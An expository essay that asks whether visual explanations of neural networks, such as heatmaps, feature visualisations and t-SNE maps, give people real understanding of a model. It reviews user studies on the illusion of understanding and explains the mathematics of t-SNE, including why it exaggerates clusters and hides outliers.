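# Visual explanations of AI models and whether visualisation alone is enough to understand them

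## What a visual explanation of an AI model shows

A visual explanation is a picture made to help people understand an AI model or one of its decisions. Most of these models are neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. The standard forms are scatter plots of how a network encodes thousands of inputs, images of what one small part of it responds to, and photographs with colour laid over the regions that affected the network's answer. To read any of them, a person needs a rough idea of how the network turns an input into an answer.

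### From a photograph to a label

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is easy to describe because it is small and old by present standards. It takes a colour photograph and outputs one of 1,000 labels, such as the name of a dog breed. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the original paper, gives its size as 650,000 units in eight layers, with 60 million adjustable numbers.

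The computation runs in one direction. The photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all. The first layer turns these into new numbers, the next layer works on the results, and so on to the last. A layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit does one small sum. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

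a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the unit's activation. In the first five layers, which are convolutional, each unit receives numbers only from a small patch of the layer below. The same set of weights slides across the whole image and produces a grid of activations called a channel. According to *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), early layers of such networks extract simple features such as edges, and later layers extract more complex ones such as car headlights. The last layer has one unit per label and leaves negative totals as they are. A formula called softmax then converts its 1,000 scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the label with the largest number is the answer.

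A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights. It starts with random values, runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For AlexNet, the program went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. The network's top label was then wrong for 37.5% of test photographs, which was considerably better than any previous result.

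A layer's representation of a photograph is the list of its units' activations when the network processes that photograph. In AlexNet's second-to-last layer, this list has 4,096 entries. In a well-trained network, the lists for photographs of two different beagles will generally be more similar than the lists for a beagle and a fire engine. The terms "layer", "activation" and "representation" also apply to today's language models, whose inputs are pieces of text.

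### Why people call such a model opaque

Anyone who has the AlexNet file can print all 60 million weights, but the printout explains nothing. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test of transparency: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. AlexNet needs roughly 1.4 billion arithmetic operations to process a single photograph. At one operation a second, without sleep, a person would take about 45 years to finish, and would then have the label but still not know why the model produced it.

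How opaque a model is also depends on who is looking at it. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish between developers who cannot interpret the computation, scientists or doctors who cannot connect it with the knowledge of their own field, and laypeople who cannot relate it to common sense. A picture that helps one of these groups may be of little help to another.

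An accurate model can still cause harm when it is used. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. Their risk was lower in the data because they had received more aggressive treatment, so the prediction would have looked correct in a test on records from the same hospitals. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk. According to Lipton, people ask for explanations when a test score leaves out something that matters once the model is in use.

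Explainable AI is the research field that tries to give people an account of a model's behaviour good enough for them to check, contest or repair it. Afroogh and several dozen colleagues say the field consolidated in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched a programme on the black-box problem. In the same year the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as granting a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Researchers have never agreed on the field's vocabulary. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without saying what the word meant. Ten years later, Afroogh and colleagues still find no agreement on whom explanations are for or how to measure their success, and some of the critics they cite consider the whole field dead.

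### Many inputs, one unit, one decision

What a visual explanation can tell anyone depends first on what it draws.

An embedding map shows many representations at once. For example, AlexNet produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each photograph. t-SNE, the best-known method for making these maps, can reduce each list to two coordinates, so that several thousand photographs can be plotted as one dot each. Photographs with similar lists tend to land close together, so a viewer might find dogs on one side, vehicles on the other and a few wolves among the dogs. The same approach works for other inputs, such as text. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), mentions a translation system whose developers mapped its representations of sentences from several languages. The developers took the map as a hint that the system encoded sentences in a common form,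 whatever the language.

In feature visualisation, a researcher picks one unit of a model and has a computer synthesise an image that activates it strongly. Lipton gives the example of a team at Google that altered images step by step to increase the activation of certain units. Dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training photographs included so many animals. A simpler way to illustrate a unit is to collect fragments of real photographs. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show twelve fragments for which one channel of the VGG-16 network contributed most to the label "dog". They interpret the channel as representing fur.

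A heatmap shows which parts of one image counted towards a model's decision about it. Achtibat and colleagues computed a heatmap for a photograph that a network had labelled "Northern Flicker", a North American woodpecker. The marks were strongest on the bird's head, especially on the black eye and a red stripe.

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns one decision and global if it concerns the model as a whole. Du, Liu and Hu (2020), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, apply this division to the entire field, both to models that are interpretable by design and to explanations added to a finished model. Heatmaps are so local that, as Lipton points out, moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. Embedding maps and feature visualisations usually count as global because what they show holds beyond any one decision, but neither covers the whole model.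 An embedding map shows how one layer encodes the photographs someone chose to plot. A feature visualisation covers a single unit or channel, and AlexNet has 650,000 units.

A network that estimates people's ages from their faces illustrates the gap between local and global pictures. Achtibat and colleagues show heatmaps for three faces, and all three highlight the eye region, although the network put one person in the age group from 3 to 7, another between 25 and 32, and the third above 60. The heatmaps show where the evidence was but not what it was. Pictures of single units can show that a unit responds to wrinkles, but not whether that unit contributed to the decision about a particular face. The researchers had to combine the two kinds of picture to attribute the youngest estimate to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles, among other features. Even then, a list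 of features falls short of a rationale, which would also explain how the evidence supports the conclusion.

### Who looks at the pictures, and what for

In their survey, Hohman and colleagues divide the audience for visual explanations by expertise into people who build networks, people who apply ready-made ones, and non-experts. Developers mostly use visualisations for diagnosis. DeepEyes, a tool in the survey, helps them find and remove channels that contribute nothing to a network's decisions. Engineers at Facebook could use ActiVis, which displays activations for both single inputs and groups of inputs, to compare how a model handled different kinds of cases.

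An auditor typically looks instead for a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. One image classifier identified horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse pictures. Such a classifier passes any test that uses photographs from the same source. A heatmap that marks the tag most strongly would give the auditor good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on it, provided the heatmap is accurate.

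A radiologist who receives a model's output on a brain scan wants to know whether to believe it for this patient, and clinicians are rarely interested in the network itself. Developers of medical imaging models have offered explanations of single decisions as extra information for the diagnosis. Meeting the clinician's need is harder than it looks, because the clinician usually has to decide from what is on the screen. A developer can work with a picture that only raises a suspicion, because she can then test that suspicion on the model.

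Students want to learn how a model works in general. Wang and colleagues interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had studied image classifiers, and concluded that a central difficulty for beginners is connecting the arithmetic of one layer with the structure of the whole network. They built a web page that shows every unit as a small tile of its activations and lets the learner click through to the calculation behind it. In an observational study with 16 students, the page made the workings of a network easier to understand, and the students enjoyed using it. Since the page also has animations and formulas, the result is weak evidence of what the tiles would have taught alone.

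Visual explanations of AI models are mostly intended for people who are not AI specialists. Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, classified 542 papers on visualisation and trust in AI, many of them under more than one heading. Of these, 424 targeted practitioners and experts in other domains, 204 targeted AI experts, 113 developers and 104 beginners. Scatter plots and similar projections were the most common visual form, appearing in 294 papers. The share of papers classed as "not evaluated", meaning that they reported no check of the visualisation, had fallen since an earlier count in 2020 but was still more than a third (196 papers).

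### How the pictures became standard

Researchers were drawing neural networks before the networks became successful. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist, 2024) traces the practice to the Hinton diagrams of the 1980s, which displayed the strengths of a network's connections. Such diagrams were impractical for AlexNet's 60 million weights, so researchers needed pictures that selected or condensed the information. Hohman and colleagues report that a 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus is often credited with popularising visualisation in machine learning. Zeiler and Fergus projected activations from inner layers back into pixels, which gave them an idea of the features each layer had learned and helped them find faults and improve the network. In 2015, Google released TensorBoard, a set of visual tools included with its machine-learning library.

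Since then, these pictures have become routine, and perhaps overused. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of research on visualisation for machine learning, found t-SNE in 16 papers, or 30.8% of its sample, and other methods for reducing data to two dimensions in 12. The review warns that without proper tuning, t-SNE can lead users to see structure that does not exist. Only two of the papers seemed to acknowledge such limitations.

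Visual explanations are usually classified as Lipton classified them, as post-hoc explanations. He distinguishes these from transparency, which concerns how a model works. People produce post-hoc explanations after training, to answer the looser question "what else can the model tell me?" Lipton puts t-SNE maps and the images full of dog faces under visualisation, and heatmaps under local explanations. His other post-hoc categories are verbal explanations and comparisons with similar cases. Post-hoc methods let people keep an accurate model instead of replacing it with a simpler one, but the explanation may not match the model's computation. Lipton warns that a developer who tunes a method to satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations. He wants anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to set a clear objective and show evidence of meeting it.

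If a picture is meant to help people understand a model, the evidence that it works has to come partly from the people who look at it. Two of the seven experts consulted by Hoque and colleagues said that providing an explanation may not be enough, because users must also comprehend it and fit it to their own idea of how the system works. A radiologist who sees coloured patches on a scan and a developer who sees dots grouped into clusters have both received some information about the model. The question is whether seeing such a picture alone makes them understand the model.

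## What understanding a model means and how it is tested

Whether a picture makes people understand a model depends on what counts as understanding. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher of science Ylikoski (2009) follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability rather than an experience. A person who understands something knows what depends on what, and can work out what would happen if things were different. She can show her understanding by controlling the thing, predicting its behaviour or explaining it to others. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. A mechanic who can repair more kinds of failure than another understands the car better.

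Understanding an AI model means having four main abilities for some range of inputs. A person who understands an image classifier can predict its output for a new photograph and say what change to the photograph would alter that output. She also notices when the model makes an error or uses a spurious cue, such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures, and can decide when to rely on the model and when to overrule it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) use a narrower definition that covers the first two abilities. Few people will have all four. A clinician might know that a model fails on blurred scans without knowing why, and that alone would help her decide when to ignore it.

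Researchers often use easier measures, such as asking people whether they trust the model, whether an explanation satisfies them, or how well they think they understand. Trust is an attitude towards the model, and more of it is not always better. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Satisfaction is a judgement of the explanation, and people can like an explanation that taught them nothing.

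The feeling of understanding is the closest of these to comprehension. Ylikoski grants that it is useful, because people need some signal that they know enough and can stop searching. But he considers it highly fallible, since people can have either the feeling or the ability without the other.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding of everyday things. A later paper, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, worked. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an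 expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. Ylikoski adds that many participants were shocked by how little they knew.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people believe they understand causal mechanisms in far more detail than they do, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In separate experiments, people judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots much more accurately. The illusion was most robust for things with visible mechanisms, so visual explanations of a model may lead people to overestimate how well they understand it.

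Ylikoski lists four reasons, suggested by Keil, why people overestimate how well they understand something. They confuse what they know with what they can read off an object in front of them. They grasp what a component does and assume that they also know how it does it. They have little idea of what a complete explanation would look like, so they cannot easily check their own, and they rarely have to give one. Someone looking at a heatmap can point to the region that mattered, because it is on the screen, and may not notice that she could not say which region would matter in the next photograph. If she learns that a channel responds to fur, she may believe that she knows how the network recognises dogs.

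Training in a subject does not reliably stop people from overrating their ability to explain it. *The Curse of Expertise* reports experiments in which people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain familiar topics, but overrated how well they could explain topics related to their college major. They apparently did not realise how much detail they had forgotten.

It is less clear what the fall in ratings measures. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, object that Rozenblit and Keil's first rating question was ambiguous, because a person who says she knows how a can opener works may mean only that she can use one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* also discusses this confusion. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three experiments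 that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. Part of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

Comparing self-ratings with correct answers avoids some of these difficulties, and a second self-rating cannot replace such a test. In the international survey reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, more than 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but about 41% picked the accepted definition and explanation when given three options for each.

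### The same illusion with an AI model

Chromik and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to AI explanations. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional platform and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It had 100 trees and used seven attributes of each borrower.

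The explanation was a heatmap laid over the table. Red marked values that raised the estimated risk, blue marked values that lowered it, and stronger colour meant a larger effect. The researchers computed the effects as Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among those who contributed to it. The effects in each row added up to the difference between the model's estimate and the base value of 32%. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by seven percentage points.

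Chromik and colleagues ran the experiment with 107 crowd workers online and, in a slightly shorter form, with 40 people under supervision. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they believed they knew the relative importance of the attributes, and a 7 meant they believed they also knew the effect of individual values and how they interact.

| Stage just completed | Mean rating, crowd workers | Mean rating, supervised group |
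|---|---|---|
| Looking at predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not included |
| Exploring the heatmap | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Predicting the model's outputs | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The crowd workers felt that they understood the model fairly well before they had seen any explanation, and the heatmap raised their ratings a little. Their mean rating fell slightly when they had to write down how the model worked, but not by a statistically significant amount, and taking the test did not lower it further. It fell sharply only when they saw their results, to below its starting level. The supervised participants spent about ten minutes exploring the heatmap, compared with under four for the crowd workers, and their ratings already dropped when they had to write an explanation.

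The test had eight questions. In six of them, participants chose one of five bands for the model's estimate of a borrower's risk. In the other two, they picked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest estimate. The crowd workers got 2.66 questions right on average and the supervised group 2.85, while random guessing would give 1.86.

Chromik and colleagues report that both groups did significantly better than chance, but random guessing is easy to beat on this test. Two of the six borrowers fell into the lowest band, so a person who ticked "0–20%" six times and guessed on the last two questions would expect 2.67 correct answers, as many as the crowd workers got. The crowd workers' answers were closer to the truth than that person's would have been, 1.22 bands away on average instead of 1.83, so they knew something. It is unclear whether they learned it from the heatmap, because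 everyone who took the test had seen it, and common sense about borrowers may have been enough.

*Making SHAP Rap*, a smaller study by Chromik, compared how well each participant felt they understood the model with how well they could predict its outputs. Of 16 participants, 11 felt they knew at least which attributes were more important than others, but only six of those 11 predicted the outputs better than chance. The interface included written explanations as well as coloured cells, so adding words did not remove the illusion of understanding.

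### Why a test score needs a baseline

In a simulation test, a person predicts a model's output on an input she has not seen. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for DARPA's explainable AI programme, describes such tasks as promising for studying people's mental models, especially when combined with interviews. It also urges researchers to report their control conditions in full. A high score can be uninformative if readers don't know what it was compared with.

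Suppose an image classifier is right on 90 of 100 test photographs, and participants have to predict whether it will be right on each one. A participant who always answers "it will be right" scores 90% without understanding anything about the model. Another participant has learned something about the model and spots six of its ten errors, but she also wrongly doubts nine of its 90 correct answers. She scores 81 + 6 = 87%, which is lower than the first participant's score.

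The general formula shows why. Let p be the share of items on which the model is right, h the share of those items on which the participant expects it to be right, and s the share of errors that she spots:

score = p × h + (1 − p) × s

For the person who always answers "right", h is 1 and s is 0, so her score is p, which rises with the model's accuracy. If the researchers instead pick equal numbers of correct outputs and errors, p is one half and the score is the average of h and s. She then gets 50%, and the participant who spots six errors in ten gets 75%.

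Real users meet errors less often than people tested on balanced items, so they may be less watchful. Researchers should therefore report h and s separately, so that readers can estimate how users with a given mix of skill and suspicion would perform at the model's real error rate.

Balancing does not remove the effect of what people already knew. A participant can guess that a dark or blurred photograph will cause trouble for any model. If the task is to predict the label, anyone who recognises a beagle can answer "beagle" and will usually be right if the classifier is accurate. Researchers can control for this with a no-explanation baseline, in which a comparable group takes the same test without the visual explanations. If that group scores 70% and the group with explanations scores 75%, the explanations account for at most five percentage points.

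Test results also depend on when participants see the heatmaps. Suppose a photograph contains a dog and a cat, and participants have to predict the model's label while looking at its heatmap. If the heatmap highlights the dog, they can simply answer "dog", so a correct prediction is poor evidence that they have learned how the model works. A stricter design shows heatmaps with the practice photographs but not the test photographs.

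### Predicting a model and working with it

Even a sound simulation test covers only one of the four abilities. Buçinca and colleagues compared this kind of test with the task most users actually have, making a decision with a model's help. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and worked with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI's explanation was either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

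In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that offered photographs. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the meals themselves, and most of them saw the AI's recommendation. Of those who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and as a group they trusted the AI more when it showed them lists. But when its recommendation was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the photographs and 48% with the lists. They felt they understood both versions equally well.

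Prediction scores, preference, trust and felt understanding all failed to show differences in how well people caught errors, which mattered most in use. Buçinca and colleagues suspect this is because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but can skip it and accept the recommendation when they judge a meal. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while doing the decision task. Eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction task, probably because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

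The second experiment also included the baselines that Chromik and colleagues' test lacked. People without any AI were right 46% of the time, people who saw only recommendations 68%, and people who also saw explanations 74%. Without the recommendations-only group, explanations would seem to have raised accuracy by 28 points, but recommendations alone accounted for 22 of those. The AI was right about 75% of the time, so a participant who copied every recommendation would have done about as well as the people who saw explanations.

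The two baseline groups had fewer than 20 members each, and the AI was simulated, with errors the researchers had planned. The experiments do not undermine the simulation test as a measure of whether people can predict a model. But researchers have to watch people make decisions to learn whether a picture reduces over-reliance, the habit of following a model when it is wrong.

### The argument for visualisation alone

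If comprehension is an ability, evidence can count for or against the claim that a visualisation alone gives understanding. "Alone" allows for a legend and brief instructions on how to read the picture, but not for a written account of the decision or a chance to experiment with the model. The argument for the claim has four premises:

1. The picture is faithful: it reflects what the model actually computed.
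2. People read it correctly.
3. It contains what their question needs.
4. What they learn from it helps them with new cases.

If all four premises hold, seeing the picture is enough. They may hold for a developer who wants to find a dead channel but fail for a radiologist who uses the same picture to decide whether to believe a diagnosis. One failed premise therefore defeats the claim for that picture, audience and question, but not necessarily for others.

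A researcher can test a visual explanation by changing the model and checking whether the picture changes too. If a heatmap looks the same after she replaces the trained weights with random numbers, it cannot reflect anything the network learned. She can also cover parts of the input photograph. Covering the region the heatmap marks most strongly should normally affect the output more than covering an unmarked region.

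A faithful picture does not have to be complete. Many philosophers of science hold that explanations are meant to help people understand, and that a deliberately simplified model can do this very well. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them, yet people can use it to predict how heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside. By the same reasoning, a picture may leave out nearly all of AlexNet's 1.4 billion operations and still explain a decision, as long as the omissions do not matter to the question being asked. Critics reply that methods that compute something other than the model's own algorithm produce only rationalisations. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and that scientists should treat them as provisional and look for ways to prove them wrong.

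*The Flatland Fallacy*, an essay on research in psychology, describes a bias that leads people to believe they understand a complex phenomenon because they have a simple account of it. The ideal gas law is a simplification, but physicists know roughly where it stops working, for example at very high pressures. Someone looking at a map that reduces 4,096 numbers to two usually doesn't know where it fails.

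The second premise fails when people draw a false conclusion from a faithful picture. Researchers can check this by asking viewers what the picture means and comparing their answers with how the method works. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, some participants inferred rules from a few coloured cells, for instance that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk. They missed that another attribute, such as gender, had also affected the estimate.

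The third premise fails if the same picture is compatible with different answers to the viewer's question. For example, the heatmaps of the age-estimating network marked the eyes whatever age it estimated. Reading them more carefully would not help, because they do not contain the answer.

Simulation tests and decision tasks bear on the fourth premise. The premise fails if people who have seen the picture do no better on new inputs than people who have not, provided that the experiment was large enough to detect a useful difference. Success is harder to interpret, because a heatmap can help people guess the model's label without reflecting anything the model computed. A heatmap that merely outlined the largest object in every photograph would often help, since an accurate classifier usually names that object. The test can catch such a heatmap only if it includes photographs on which the model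 relies on something a person would ignore, such as the copyright tag next to a horse.

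## How t-SNE draws a map of a model's internal representations

An embedding map satisfies the first premise if what it shows about a set of representations is true. Most such maps come from t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP, a newer, related method. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) developed t-SNE from an earlier method, SNE.

The program takes only the lists of activations from the network, such as AlexNet's 4,096 numbers for each photograph. It does not use labels such as "dog", which the analyst uses only to colour the finished dots.

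### From distances to similarities

Let xᵢ be the list for photograph i, and n the number of photographs. The distance between two lists, written ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, is ordinary straight-line distance extended to 4,096 dimensions: subtract the lists entry by entry, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. t-SNE converts each distance into a similarity:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

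The numerator is the height of a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on photograph i. It is close to 1 if the two lists are nearly the same and drops towards 0 as they differ more. The width σᵢ determines how quickly it drops. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every other photograph k, so the similarities seen from photograph i sum to 1. p(j|i) is therefore the probability of drawing photograph j if someone picked a neighbour for i at random, in proportion to the height of the curve. The program sets p(i|i) to 0.

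A single width would not suit all photographs, because some have many close neighbours and others have few. The user instead chooses a number called the perplexity, and the program searches for the σᵢ that produces this perplexity for each photograph:

perplexity = 2^Hᵢ, where Hᵢ = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Hᵢ is the entropy of the probabilities, and it rises as they spread more evenly over the other photographs. If 30 photographs have equal probabilities and the rest have zero, Hᵢ is log₂ 30 and the perplexity is 30. Perplexity is therefore roughly the number of neighbours with a sizeable probability, and van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. The program ends up with a narrow curve where the data is crowded and a wide one where it is sparse.

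Photograph j may matter more to i than i does to j, so the program averages the two directions:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

These values sum to one over all pairs. Even a photograph unlike all the others has similarities that add up to more than 1/(2n), so its position always influences the result.

### From similarities to positions

Let yᵢ be the position of photograph i on the page. t-SNE computes similarities between positions with a different curve:

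qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The curve is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the "t" in t-SNE. It falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. The denominator sums over all pairs of different photographs k and l, so the q's also add up to one.

A good map is one whose q's match the p's. The program measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

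C = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

C is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. It penalises some errors more than others. Suppose a pair has p = 0.01, but the map places the two dots so far apart that q = 0.0001. With natural logarithms, this pair adds 0.046 to C. If the values are swapped, so that dissimilar photographs sit close together, the pair contributes −0.0005. That error still raises C slightly and indirectly, because the q's must sum to one and the excess is missing from other pairs. Minimising C therefore favours maps that keep similar photographs together.

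The dots start at random positions near the centre of the page. The program then moves them step by step to reduce C, using its gradient:

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

Van der Maaten and Hinton compare this to a set of springs between the dots. A spring pulls two dots together if p is larger than q and pushes them apart if p is smaller. In their experiments the program ran for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 they multiplied every p by four, which makes groups contract early and leaves empty space for them to move through. The program stops at an arrangement that small shifts cannot improve. This may not be the best arrangement, and a different random start can produce a different map.

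UMAP also arranges dots by attraction and repulsion. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes how the program first builds a network of weighted links between neighbouring data points and then lays out this network on the page. The user sets the number of neighbours directly, instead of setting the perplexity as in t-SNE. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP does not scale the similarities of all pairs to sum to one, and it minimises a cross-entropy instead of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Another setting controls how tightly the dots may pack.

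### Why gaps widen

Two dimensions have too little room for the neighbourhoods of a high-dimensional space. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume of a ten-dimensional ball by 1,024, but the area of a circle by only four. A photograph can therefore have many others at a moderate distance, too many to fit in the ring around its dot on the map. In the older SNE method, the weak attraction of these moderately distant points added up and crushed the whole map towards the centre. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem.

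t-SNE solves this problem by using the slowly falling curve only for distances between dots on the page. In a simplified calculation with a width of σ = 1 and the denominators ignored, the similarity between two representations at distance d is exp(−d²/2), and the similarity between two dots at distance y is 1/(1 + y²). Setting the two equal gives y = √(exp(d²/2) − 1).

| Distance between representations (d) | Similarity | Matching distance on the page (y) |
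|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 9.4 |

The smallest distance shrinks a little and the largest more than triples. A photograph that is three times as far away as another in the model's representation ends up almost 12 times as far away on the page. Groups therefore contract while the space between them grows, so a modest difference between dogs and vehicles can become a wide gap.

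No real map has exactly these distances, because t-SNE divides each similarity by a total over all pairs, uses a different width for each photograph, and must fit thousands of pairs at once. But the mismatch between the two curves remains, and van der Maaten and Hinton intended it, so that a much larger distance on the page would represent a moderate one in the data.

### What a viewer may read from a map

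t-SNE is designed mainly to preserve near neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested this on scanned handwritten digits, using a variant of the method for large data sets. A simple classifier that gave each digit the label of its nearest neighbour was wrong 5.75% of the time when it used all 784 pixel values and 5.13% when it used only the two map coordinates, so the map kept almost all the information this classifier needed.

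A dot's neighbours on the map can still be misleading. Some inputs resemble two groups that do not resemble each other, but the map draws each input as a single dot, which cannot sit in both groups. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) gives an example from a UMAP map of a network that reads house numbers. The network had mistaken a 1 for a 7, and the map placed the image only among the sevens, although its representation was also similar to those of ones. A developer using the map to find the cause of the mistake would have missed the similarity to ones. The researchers propose drawing such an input several times, once in each group it belongs to.

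The size of a cluster on the map has no meaning. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, a 2016 article by Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson in the online machine-learning journal *Distill*, maps two artificial clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other. They look about the same size on the map because t-SNE uses a narrow curve in dense regions and a wide one in sparse regions, which makes both look equally crowded. So if photographs of beagles form a larger patch than photographs of fire engines, the network does not necessarily encode beagles with more variety.

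Distances between clusters are unreliable too. The same article tests t-SNE on three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50, the map gave a good idea of the arrangement, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave a good result. An analyst who does not know the true arrangement cannot tell from the map whether the perplexity was right.

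A t-SNE map can show clusters in data that has none. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson sampled 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional bell curve, and at a perplexity of 2 the map seemed to show dramatic clusters. At a perplexity of 30 the clusters disappeared and the points were spread evenly, which is a fair picture of such data. Distill therefore recommends comparing maps at several perplexities, which is a useful check.

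### The same map from strong and weak clusters

It might seem that a careful choice of settings would at least make it safe to conclude that widely separated clusters on the map are widely separated in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that it does not. Their argument starts from a simple property of the first formula. Suppose that every squared distance grows by the same constant c. Each Gaussian then becomes

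exp(−(d² + c) / 2σ²) = exp(−c / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The same extra factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The p's and the perplexity therefore don't change, and t-SNE minimises the same function.

For example, two groups of photographs might have representations that are 1 apart within each group and 10 apart across groups. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 100, gives 10,001 and 10,100, or distances of 100.005 and 100.499. Photographs in the other group are now only half a percent farther away than those in the same group, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps as before.

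Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, the score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. In the example, the score falls from 0.9 to about 0.005. They prove that for any data set with clusters and any fraction between zero and one, there is another data set whose average score is that fraction of the original's, and t-SNE can produce the same maps from both at every perplexity. They also built such a data set from real measurements of 2,638 blood cells. Its map was hard to tell from the original's, although its clusters were far weaker.

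The theorem concerns how strong the clusters are, not which points belong to them. Adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the order of the distances unchanged, so each point in the impostor still has the same nearest neighbours. Ignoring such a constant can also be useful, because random noise in thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and a method that ignores that amount may recover groups that the noise had obscured. Earlier mathematical work had also shown that t-SNE will display clusters that are sufficiently well separated in the data, but seeing clusters on a map doesn't prove that the data have well-separated clusters.

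The same paper reports that t-SNE can hide outliers, meaning inputs far from all others, by placing them among the other points. Every input keeps a minimum share of the similarities, so t-SNE pulls even the most unusual ones towards the rest. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the others. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the fraudulent transactions separate. An auditor who looks for unusual inputs on a t-SNE map may therefore miss them.

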